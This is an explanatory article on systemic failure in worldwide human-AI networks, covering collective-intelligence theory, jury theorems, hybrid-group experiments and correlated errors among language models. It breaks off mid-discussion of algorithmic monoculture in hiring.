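# Systemic failure in worldwide networks of people and AI

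## What a worldwide network of people and AI is, and what its failure means

Systemic failure happens when a whole network, and not just some of its parts, stops performing a function. Economists developed the idea to study banks, and the European Union has since used the related term "systemic risk" in two laws on digital technology, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. Lawmakers and researchers are now concerned about a network of people and artificial intelligence (AI). Well over a billion people use AI to find information, check it and act on it, and a few companies run the models and computers behind it. An error or outage at one of those companies can affect many countries on the same day. It is much less certain whether it could do lasting damage to the whole network.

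### Collective intelligence and the hybrid collective

Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, define collective intelligence as the emergent outcome of many individuals' efforts, meaning a result that no member produces alone. They distinguish it from the wisdom of crowds. If a hundred people guess the number of sweets in a jar, their average guess may be accurate even though they never spoke to each other. By contrast, a hundred editors of one encyclopaedia article read each other's edits, object, revise and divide up the work.

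In recent years the field has begun to count AI systems as members of such groups. A hybrid collective is a network of people and AI systems whose joint judgements and actions no single member produces. The definition doesn't require the group to do well, because anyone who studies failure needs a term that still applies when the group is wrong. Much of the literature makes success part of its definitions. Cui and Yasseri, for example, define collective intelligence as superior to the intelligence of the individuals.

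Cui and Yasseri describe a hybrid group of people and machines as a network with three layers of links. The information layer carries messages, the physical layer consists of tangible contact between people and machines, and the cognition layer holds mental processes such as remembering and making sense of things, which nobody observes directly. For example, a company can log how often an engineer consults a model but not how far the engineer defers to its answer, because deference belongs to the cognition layer.

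### The network in late 2026

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on 29 September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use the company's chatbot ChatGPT every week, according to Rocha's *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas* (2026). A month later Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that its rival app Gemini had passed a billion monthly users, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users* reports that AI Mode in Google's search engine served over a billion people a month by July. Adding these numbers together would mean little, because the same person may appear in all three and a monthly count includes people who opened the app once. The spread across countries is clearer, because more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English,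 according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*.

The network also includes AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools and messages. OpenAI's two agent products, ChatGPT Work and Codex, had over 35 million weekly users in September, as 三易生活 reported in *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026). That is about one for every 34 people who use ChatGPT, so only a minority still delegate work on this scale. Inside OpenAI, it is the norm. OpenAI's *the work now within reach* reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation in mid-August. OpenAI builds and sells agents, so it is probably among their heaviest users, and its figure is a better guide to where heavy users may go than to what the average office does.

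Chat between one person and one model is the simplest link. In September OpenAI added Space, a lasting workspace where teams, ChatGPT and always-on personal agents called Dots share information and work on projects (Scribner, *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*, 2026). A new type of document, Pages, lets people and agents write together. Other links bypass conversation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from the AI company Anthropic, connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents communicate with one another. An event in another program can now start an automated task through MCP (赛博禅心, *OpenAI年度发布会实录*, 2026), so work may begin without anyone typing a request. Businesses can also let a model choose among fixed outcomes, such as approving or rejecting an application.

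Providers are the companies that run the AI models or computing services on which others depend. Search Engine Land put ChatGPT's share of the market for AI tools at 62.5%, when it had about 900 million weekly users. This share is weak evidence because it depends on what counts as a tool, and the market has changed since. In *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, 문 (2026) attributes ChatGPT's slower growth in 2026 to competition from Google and Anthropic.

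Competing apps can still depend on the same provider, though. Google rents out computing power as well as running Gemini, and its cloud revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.71 billion in the third quarter, as Xinhua reported in *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). OpenAI lets people use their ChatGPT allowance inside the products of 16 partner companies, and it offers managed agents together with Amazon's cloud business. A firm that buys from three of those partners may depend on OpenAI for all three products. Market shares for apps do not measure this shared dependence, which was briefly visible in the simultaneous outage of September 2026.

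### From the World Brain to patchwork AGI

People hoped for a common mind of humanity before there were computers. In *World Brain* (1938), the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a permanent World Encyclopaedia, which an editorial organisation would keep up to date with material from every university. He thought of it as a mental clearing house and expected it to serve world peace. He also warned that some of its early promoters might come to treat it as their property.

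Wells wanted a centre, but the global brain has none. Peter Russell coined the phrase in 1982, and Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel developed the idea into a scientific theory from the 1990s on. In this theory, the internet ties its users into one system for processing information, web links act as synapses, and order arises without anyone in command. Critics feared that this would make humanity uniform, and defenders replied that distributed intelligence needs diverse and independent members. The network of 2026 fits neither Wells's picture nor the global brain well, because nobody plans the billions of exchanges at its edge, yet very many of them pass through models that a few companies train, update and can switch off.

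Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a general-purpose AI system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Most safety research has assumed that it would arrive as one system from one developer. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) offers a newer hypothesis, that AGI may first emerge from such a network as a patchwork of narrower agents with complementary skills. In the paper's example, a client wants a financial analysis. Agent A divides up the job, agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D runs code to find the trends. Agent A then assembles the summary, which none of the four could have produced alone.

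They expect more of this largely for economic reasons. The most powerful model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialist models, and protocols such as MCP let agents find and use one another's skills. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains expensive, but if standards bring the cost close to zero, connections could multiply faster than people build safeguards. General capability might emerge slowly, or abruptly with a better program for distributing tasks. Tomašev and colleagues would still call a network that included people patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hired human experts only for narrow jobs or for work in the physical world.

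There might be no clear day when it arrives. They suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no single member can solve, across many fields, and for stable clusters with heavy traffic between them.

It remains a hypothesis. Four agents writing a report show that agents can divide labour, which is far less than doing every task a human can. The argument also depends on gaps in what single models could do in December 2025, so it weakens as single models improve. Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that agents may be copies of one base model, because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. But the layers of safeguards they propose for the network are robust only if the layers fail in largely uncorrelated ways, and copies of one model are unlikely to fail that way.

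### What counts as failure of the whole

The usual definitions of systemic failure come from finance, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces how they changed. Kaufman and Scott wrote of breakdowns in an entire system as opposed to its components. Schwarcz emphasized an event that sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. A definition like Schwarcz's excludes a hundred hospitals that make the same mistake because they use the same model, since no chain connects them. It is safer to define systemic failure by what the network loses and to consider separately how the loss came about.

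Whether an event qualifies depends on which function the network has lost, how widely, for how long, and whether the network can repair itself. These criteria draw heavily on Hacker and colleagues, who found four recurring dimensions in definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems: scale, harm to the collective beyond the sum of individual harms, possible irreversibility, and complexity. The test omits complexity because it makes a failure hard to predict but no worse. The length of time required varies by function, because a hospital can do without its drug records for less time than a marketing department can do without slogans. Repair depends largely on the fallback, meaning the people, skills, tools and stocks that keep a function going when AI is absent or wrong.

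The failure of one system is usually not a systemic failure. A chatbot that invents a court case may cause trouble for a lawyer who cites it, but courts and other lawyers can still check whether the case exists.

A takeover by one AI is a different danger, which requires a system with its own aims and the power to impose them. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models have no such aims because they take their goals from users' prompts, whereas living things evolved a drive to maintain themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach the opposite conclusion about superhuman AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Systemic failure is possible whichever view is right, because a network can lose a function while every model in it does roughly what its makers intended.

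### How failures spread and where they arise

In a common-cause failure, several parts fail together because they share a cause, without one affecting another. Suppose a hundred pharmacies use the same model to read handwritten prescriptions, and an update makes it misread one abbreviation. All hundred make the same mistake, though they have had no contact with each other. In contagion, failure spreads from one member to another through a link between them. For example, one firm's agent enters the wrong bank account for a supplier in a shared document, another firm's agent copies it, and the second firm pays a stranger. In a cascade, each failure causes the next by adding load or removing support. For example, a provider goes down, and its customers switch to a competitor and overload the competitor's servers. Both sets of customers then move to a smaller company, which cannot handle the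 traffic either.

The remedy depends on the mechanism. Cutting every link between the pharmacies would have changed nothing, but cutting a link in time would have saved the firm that paid. Spare servers help against overload but not against a misread abbreviation. Real events often involve more than one mechanism.

Hacker and colleagues sort AI systemic risk by the level at which it appears. At the level of a single model, the risk is monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models. One biased language model can then distort hiring, lending and content moderation at once. Several models can fail together because their developers used similar data or designs, and trading firms that rely on them may then all sell at the same time. When a company embeds a model in a large platform, the platform can spread harmful output or feed it back. For example, Grok, the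 chatbot on the social network X, produced intimate images of people without their consent on a large scale. An institution may also build a model into its decisions. Police forces have done this with crime prediction, and old biases then affect where they send officers.

This scheme is partly meant to criticise the AI Act, which presumes systemic risk mainly where a model's training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A small model deep inside critical infrastructure can fall below that threshold. The criticism seems right, but the scheme's examples apply the term too broadly. Biased policing is a grave wrong to the people it affects, but it can go on for years while the wider network keeps all its functions. By the four questions, it is a serious harm at the level of an institution, and it is systemic failure only if something larger fails, such as the ability of courts in many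 places to correct it.

### Three cases

A two-hour outage of ChatGPT would not be a systemic failure. Two hours are one eighty-fourth of a week, so if 1.2 billion people use the service at least once a week, at least 14 million of them would be using it in an average two-hour period. They would lose one company's answers but still have search engines, colleagues and rival models, and the company's engineers would restore the service the same day. The outage would be systemic if the users who switched brought down the rival models as well, or if essential services in many countries had no fallback for those two hours.

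The financial crisis of 2008 meets all of these criteria. Banks grew unwilling to lend to one another after Lehman Brothers collapsed that September, and the financial system largely lost its ability to supply credit. The damage crossed borders within weeks, and many economies needed years to recover. The banks could not restore confidence on their own, so governments and central banks had to provide money and guarantees from outside. A worldwide network of people and AI may have less outside help available if the officials who would organise a rescue consult the same models as everyone else.

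In the hardest case, the network fails while every server is running. For example, every leading model might come to describe a cheap building sealant as fireproof when it is not. Architects would ask a model, inspectors would check the answer with another model, insurers would do the same, and new handbooks would repeat the claim. Hacker and colleagues list large-scale hallucinations (false statements that models present as true) among the risks that can destabilise institutions but that both European laws overlook.

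A false belief that everyone shares is not enough for systemic failure. People shared many such beliefs before there were computers, and corrected many of them. The failure is systemic when the network loses its ability to check what it believes. If a few laboratories go on setting fire to samples, and builders listen to them, the network can repair itself and the episode is an expensive mistake. If the laboratories closed because the models always agreed with one another, nothing inside the network prompts anyone to look, and the error lasts until buildings burn. Even then it would be hard to say how long the failure had gone on, because checking declined over years and no alarm went off when it stopped. The inspectors treated the agreement of several models as confirmation, but it would have been confirmation only to the extent that the models had reached their answers independently.

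## When groups think better than their members

The mathematics of agreement among independent judges dates from 1785, when the French philosopher Condorcet considered a group voting between two answers, one of them correct. His jury theorem assumes that every judge has the same better-than-even chance of being right and that their errors are statistically independent. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group than in a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

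If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, it takes 17 such judges for the majority to be right more than 80% of the time, but 1,771 if each judge is right only 51% of the time.

A larger jury is more likely to be right if each judge is right 60% of the time. Two judges added to an odd-numbered jury can change the verdict only if it was decided by one vote and they both vote against it. When the margin is one vote, they turn a wrong verdict into a right one with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 14.4%, and a right one into a wrong one with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 9.6%. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, these probabilities are swapped, and a jury of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

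### Juries that share their evidence

A secret ballot stops jurors from copying one another, but it doesn't make their votes independent, because they heard the same witnesses, share a language and habits of reasoning, and sat in the same hot room. If the star witness lied convincingly, for example, many jurors are likely to make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats such common causes as the main problem with Condorcet's version of the jury theorem.

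Later theorems allow for this by letting the judges' competence vary from case to case. The supplement has an example in which a judge's chance of being right ranges from 0, where the evidence misleads everyone, to 1, where it is plain. The average is 60%, the same as for the judges above. But in about 17% of cases the evidence favors the wrong answer, and a bigger crowd is more likely to be wrong. In another 15% the evidence favors neither answer. Even a crowd of unlimited size would be right only about 75% of the time. Larger groups are still right more often than smaller ones in this version, but the evidence their members share limits how accurate they can be.

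Extra members can also make a group less accurate if they are worse than the existing ones. If an expert who is right 90% of the time decides by majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the committee is right only 79% of the time.

### Averages and the value of disagreement

For numerical guesses there is an exact rule, which the social scientist Scott Page popularised as the diversity prediction theorem:

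crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses

The crowd's guess here is the mean of all the guesses, and the variance is their average squared distance from that mean. If a jar holds 100 sweets and three people guess 90, 105 and 120, their squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175. The mean guess is 105, so the variance is (225 + 0 + 225) / 3 = 150. The crowd's squared error is 175 − 150 = 25, which matches the mean's error of 5.

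Now suppose all three people guess 113. Each has a squared error of 169, slightly lower than the average for the first three people. But the crowd's squared error is also 169, much higher than the first crowd's, because their errors don't cancel.

The rule is an identity, true of any set of guesses, so it can't predict whether a particular crowd will do well. It also doesn't show that disagreement is good in itself, because someone who guesses 5,000 adds a lot of variance but even more error.

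Page and the economist Lu Hong made a bolder claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their simulation, each solver searches a ring of 2,000 points with random heights, using only three step lengths. It checks the points those distances ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher one, and stops when it finds none. In a group of ten, each solver starts where the last one got stuck. Ten solvers picked at random finished about two points higher on a 100-point scale than the ten best individual performers, largely because the best performers used similar steps and got stuck in the same places.

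Hong and Page also published a theorem to this effect. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem needs an extra assumption to hold, and that the repaired version has little content. The theorem assumes that wherever one solver is stuck, some other solver in the population can make progress, so a large enough random group is bound to find the best solution. The group of "best" solvers, drawn from an enormous pool, consists of copies of a single solver. Thompson also argued that randomness, not diversity, explained the simulation's results.

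Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that the solvers' differences do explain the result. But Singer, Patrick Grim and colleagues found in the same year that the result depends on how smooth the ring is. On a smoother ring, a method that works in one place tends to work in the next, and the best performers often win.

Thompson's criticism of the theorem seems right, and the simulation supports only the modest conclusion that variety can matter more than ability on some hard problems. The theorem's losing team consists of identical copies, which is an odd assumption about people but describes some groups of AI agents quite well. For example, a company might fill all ten places on a team with the top-ranked model.

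### What happens when members see each other's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions on topics such as Switzerland's population density and crime. The students sat in groups of twelve, gave five estimates for each question and earned money for accuracy. Between estimates, depending on the condition, they saw the group's average, every member's estimate, or no information about the others' answers.

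When students saw what others had answered, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's collective estimate did not become more accurate. The danger is greatest for someone outside the group, such as a minister who gets similar, confident answers from twelve advisers and takes the narrow range as a sign of accuracy.

By the diversity prediction theorem, if variance falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the average member must have become more accurate, as the psychologist Simon Farrell pointed out in a published reply in 2011. Copying can therefore help the members who copy even when it does not improve the crowd's estimate. Discussion can do more than an exchange of numbers, because members who share their sources give one another new evidence, although their judgements then rest on more similar evidence.

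The harm that influence does depends on how evenly it is spread. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2010), the economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson modelled people who start with independent estimates that are right on average, then repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours'. If the network reaches a consensus, it is a weighted average of the original estimates, and each person's weight measures their influence. Golub and Jackson proved that, as the group grows, the consensus approaches the truth if and only if the largest weight shrinks towards zero.

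Suppose a newspaper's readers repeatedly update their opinions, each giving half the weight to the editor's opinion and half to their own previous one. The editor gives half the weight to her own opinion and spreads the rest evenly over the readers. Her first estimate ends up with half the weight in the consensus, however many readers she has. If she was off by 20, the consensus will be off by about 10 even if the readers' own errors cancel out and nobody lies or is stupid. An AI model that hundreds of millions of people consult could play the editor's role, but its weight in the consensus would depend on how much people defer to it, which is hard to observe.

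### Speed against exploration

Groups often have to search for a solution rather than judge a question, and fast communication can then help or hurt, depending on the problem. In *Propagation of Innovations in Networked Groups* (2008), Mason, Jones and Goldstone had people guess numbers for points and see their neighbours' guesses and scores. When the scores rose towards a single peak, groups with many long-range connections did well, because a good guess reached everyone quickly. When people could settle on a mediocre peak and miss a better one, groups made up of local cliques did better. In a fast network, everyone can adopt the first decent answer, leaving nobody to look for a better one.

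Later evidence is mixed. Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments with groups of 16 people. *Collaborative learning in networks* reports that the faster networks did better, even on a problem designed to favour slow ones. But *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reviews work in which partly connected groups reached complex innovations that fully connected groups never produced.

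The members' habits may explain some of the conflict. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) cites research in which fast networks worked best when members copied the most common solution, and badly when they copied the most successful one. Fast networks and copying the most successful solution each speed up convergence. Networks that start sparse and grow denser can also beat any fixed design, because members explore separately before they pool what they find.

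### When some members are AI

These theories describe groups whose members are all of one kind. According to Hemmatian and colleagues, when a group includes AI, both its members and the links between them vary in kind. AI agents exchange messages quickly and almost without loss, while a person and an AI can communicate only as fast as the person can read. A network that looks evenly connected may therefore be very tightly connected among its AI members. The network's operators can also copy or reset an agent at will, so a few near-duplicates can make up much of a group. Groups of AI agents can also settle on a bias that none of them has alone.

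Hemmatian and colleagues draw several predictions from this and openly label them conjectures:

- An AI in a central position will speed up agreement and, on hard problems, cause the group to settle too early.
- One person directing many agents will become the bottleneck for checking their work.
- An AI that connects separate groups of people will spread information faster but distort it and make the groups more alike.
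- An AI that passes difficult cases to people will misroute the most important ones if its confidence is badly calibrated.
- The AI part of a network will reach consensus before the people have begun to explore, unless someone imposes pauses at a human pace.

All five are plausible, but they rest mostly on studies of only people or only AI. Nobody has yet tested them properly in large, long-lived groups of both.

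Slightly more evidence supports the idea that a little AI helps a group but too much harms it. In one experiment that Youngblood and colleagues describe, players had to choose a colour different from all their neighbours' while seeing only those neighbours. Bots that occasionally chose at random helped the group out of dead ends when they were at the centre of the network. Bots that chose at random more often, or were at the edge, did not help. These bots were very simple programs, though, and the harm from too much AI has a separate explanation, which is that trust and shared understanding decline once people are in the minority.

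### Evidence that mixed groups do better

The best evidence on joint judgement comes from medicine. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 diagnoses by physicians from an online training platform. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses in order. A program matched different names for the same disease and added up the scores. A diagnosis earned one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. Each source's points counted for more if it had been accurate on a separate set of cases.

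Four of the five models beat the average physician, and the five combined outperformed 85% of physicians. Even so, adding a single physician's answers improved every model. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

The gain came from members making different errors. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual physician had listed it, most often in first place. Models likewise listed correct diagnoses that physicians had missed. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than a model and a physician who were both wrong. These differences in error are a weaker and more realistic form of the independence Condorcet assumed.

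The study has limits as a guide to hospitals. Zöller and colleagues pooled answers that physicians and models had given separately. This kept the answers independent, which they would not be if a doctor had read a model's suggestion first. Editors chose the cases partly for their teaching value, so the gain is probably an upper bound. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Physicians added least to the best model, and they may add even less to its successors.

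Joint search shows a similar advantage. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass", from scores for how close in meaning each guess was. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and the player in each round saw the best guess so far. The best score averaged 87.8 over the rounds for groups of people and AI, compared with 65.3 for groups of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. Mixing Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 raised the score only to 72.8.

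The AI-only groups stopped improving after the fifth round. In 99% of rounds they searched close to the hint they received, even when its score was poor, whereas people moved further away from bad hints. The trade-off between speed and exploration predicts this early settling. The mixed groups' advantage was mostly speed, however, because people working in sequence without AI had caught up by the last two rounds.

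Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, studied variety in a task with no right answer. They placed 879 people and agents running GPT-4o in five-by-five grids. Every grid began with the same short story, in which John can't find his door key because his cat is playing with it. In each of 25 rounds, the member at each position chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. One grid held only people, one held only AI, and one held both.

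The AI-only stories started out the most varied and then became more alike, drifting towards cosmic themes and words such as "celestial". On a scale where 1 would mean no overlap in wording, their variety fell by 0.034, while that of the mixed network rose by 0.098 and ended the highest of the three. People kept John, the cat and the keys, and the AI agents threw out most of the original story and brought in new material. (Hemmatian and colleagues assign these roles the other way round, which doesn't fit the data.)

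That result is narrower than it sounds, because the AI-only network was still the most varied over the whole experiment, at 0.880 against 0.860 for the mixed network and 0.823 for people alone. Human raters also found its stories far more creative, at 3.6 out of 5 against 2.3 for the mixed network and 2.5 for people alone. *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, a larger follow-up with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI bots, gives stronger support for mixed networks. They combined high creativity with the greatest variety across the rounds, and people wrote more varied stories in them than in people-only networks.

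Giving many people the same assistant can have the opposite effect. In a study that Youngblood and colleagues review, people had to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. Those who worked unaided all came up with distinct ideas. Among those who used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas overlapped with others, and nine people named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The participants never saw each other's work, so they couldn't notice the repetition and try something else. Most everyday use of chatbots is probably more like this than like a grid in which half the members are human.

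### The conditions

The word game and the medical study also had ways to check answers. The game scored every guess, and an expert panel had settled the correct diagnoses in advance. A group cannot learn that it is wrong from a vote or an average alone, so a network outside the laboratory needs some way to test its answers and act on the result. AI members may make this harder. Hemmatian and colleagues report that an agent may drop a correct answer to match the majority, and that telling it to defend its position can make the problem worse.

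A network of people and AI can be expected to think better than its members to the extent that it meets five conditions:

- Competence: members are right more often than wrong on the question at hand. A good average can hide a class of questions on which the evidence misleads nearly everyone.
- Independence: members' errors have different causes. Otherwise a very large group may be worth no more than a few separate judges.
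- Dispersed influence: no member's share in the final opinion stays large as the network grows.
- Variety: members search in different ways, and keep doing so for some time after the first good answer appears.
- Working correction: someone checks the answers against the world, and the others change their minds when a check fails.

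## Errors that many AI systems share

Errors are correlated when different judges tend to be wrong on the same questions in the same direction. AI models can share errors without communicating, just as jurors can when they all believe the same lying witness. The most obvious source is monoculture, where many people rely on the same model or closely related ones. But models from rival companies also share errors, so a network with many suppliers may have less variety than it appears to.

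### The effective number of judges

The effective number is how many fully independent judges would be as informative as a given group of correlated ones. The formula for it comes from survey statistics. Suppose N judges estimate the same quantity, each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The variance of their average error adds up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

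variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

The average of n independent judges has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Dividing the numerator and denominator by N gives 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N). As N grows, (1 − ρ)/N shrinks towards zero, so the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. This limit exists because averaging cancels only the part of each judge's error that the others don't share. If ρ is 0.25, for example, a thousand judges are equivalent to 3.99 independent ones, and a million are still equivalent to fewer than four.

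The formula is exact for averages but only approximate for majority votes. It can also make a group look more reliable than it is, because a correlation ignores any error that is the same on every question. If all the judges guess ten points too high every time, ρ may be zero, but averaging their guesses will not remove the ten-point error.

Begin, Gho and colleagues applied the formula to AI agents in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026). In a prediction market, participants bet on the answer to a question, and the price serves as the group's estimate. AI agents already trade on such markets. In the experiment, each agent chose which of two answers was true for questions designed around popular misconceptions. It started with $100 and bet only when its confidence exceeded the market price, so accurate agents grew richer and gained influence.

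When agents running the same model answered separately, their errors had a correlation of about 0.68. Ten of them are therefore equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent judges. Between different models the correlation was about 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more agents could help very little, because the equivalent number of independent judges cannot exceed about 1.5 with the same model or 2.5 with different models.

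A market of ten honest agents running on the same model was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The nine extra agents brought no visible benefit, but the market's result has a margin of error of about five points, so the experiment doesn't show that they did harm. Accuracy also stayed flat when Begin and colleagues varied the number of agents from 5 to 40. The models were small, and questions about misconceptions may produce more shared errors than most questions do.

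### How often different models make the same mistake

Larger comparisons have found similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it looked at the questions both got wrong, because two good models will often agree simply by being right. In a set of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random picks among the three wrong options would match one time in three. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, though, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others.

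Models from the same company shared more errors than other pairs, and so did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even across companies and architectures. An older Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

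Kohli (2026) measured how shared errors affect a panel of AI models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could raise that number to at most 2.6.

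The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. On two other collections of questions, the best member beat the panel. The nine models all agreed on 319 of the sentence pairs and were wrong on 9% of those, so treating a unanimous panel as near-certain would be a large mistake. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

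Adding more models did not help when Li, Yu and Li ran 32 of them on questions from the same three collections. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports between 2.0 and 2.2 effective votes. The count depends on the purpose. For reproducing the spread of human opinion on each question, rather than just the majority answer, the same panels were equivalent to 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. Measured only by the variety of their errors, they were equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5.

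Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members with lower-ranked models whose errors differed more. The panels became more varied and their accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, but the researchers measured the gain on the same questions they had used to choose the replacements. This result fits the modest version of Hong and Page's claim about variety and ability.

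Correlations also depend on the task. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.49 among 13 models that graded chatbot answers on two datasets with human reference judgements, and 0.71 on a third dataset with reference scores from GPT-4. At these correlations, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 2.0 and 1.4 independent judges, respectively.

### Forecasts, and whether people adopt the models' bias

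In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model's error was the probability it gave minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and they hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. With errors this correlated, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, a shared bias that the correlations don't measure.

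These correlations probably exaggerate how alike the models are. Suppose two careful forecasters, working separately, both give an earthquake a 5% chance. Both are wrong by 95 points if it strikes and by 5 if it doesn't. Their errors are correlated because they are forecasting the same unpredictable event, not because they share a flaw. Spiro compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from these 568 questions.

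Spiro also asked whether people had adopted the models' bias. For 179 questions open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus community's forecast just before the launch with its forecast from February 2023. The community had moved slightly towards what the models would later predict. But it had also moved towards what happened, and once Spiro adjusted for this, he found no significant influence from the models.

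This is weak evidence that people resist AI bias. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and ChatGPT was a few months old at the second measurement. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, with an average squared error of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model, so they had little reason to defer. The result provides almost no evidence about ordinary users in 2026, who often ask a model because they don't know the answer.

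### Where shared errors come from

Researchers usually propose three causes: shared data, similar training and similar design. Most large models learn from much of the same public internet, so they pick up the same facts, framings and false claims. Spiro found a hint of this in forecasting errors. Before ChatGPT existed, Metaculus forecasters overestimated and underestimated in much the same fields as the models did later, with a correlation of 0.87. The models may have learned this bias from human writing. But the comparison covered only five fields, so the match could be chance, and it disappeared in the later questions.

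The best experimental evidence concerns preference training, a common final step in which a model learns to produce the answers that raters prefer. Begin and colleagues used Tulu 3, a family of open models whose developers had released versions from before and after this step. Preference training raised the correlation between the errors of separate runs from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. This is probably because a model that used to spread its answers over several possibilities now gives the favoured one nearly every time, right or wrong. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so a developer would have good reason to accept the loss of variety. The experiment compared runs of one model with each other, so it explains why using many copies of a model adds so little, but it doesn't show that preference training makes rival companies'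 models alike.

Similar design seems to matter less than one might expect. Nearly all leading language models use some version of the transformer architecture, and Kim and colleagues found more shared errors among models with the same base architecture. But in Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family had a correlation of 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46. A buyer who chooses one model from each company gets some protection against a fault in one company's product, but the models' errors are still far from independent.

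### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Shared errors can do harm even if the shared model is better than what it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for hiring. In their setup, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that gives every firm that uses it the same ranking.

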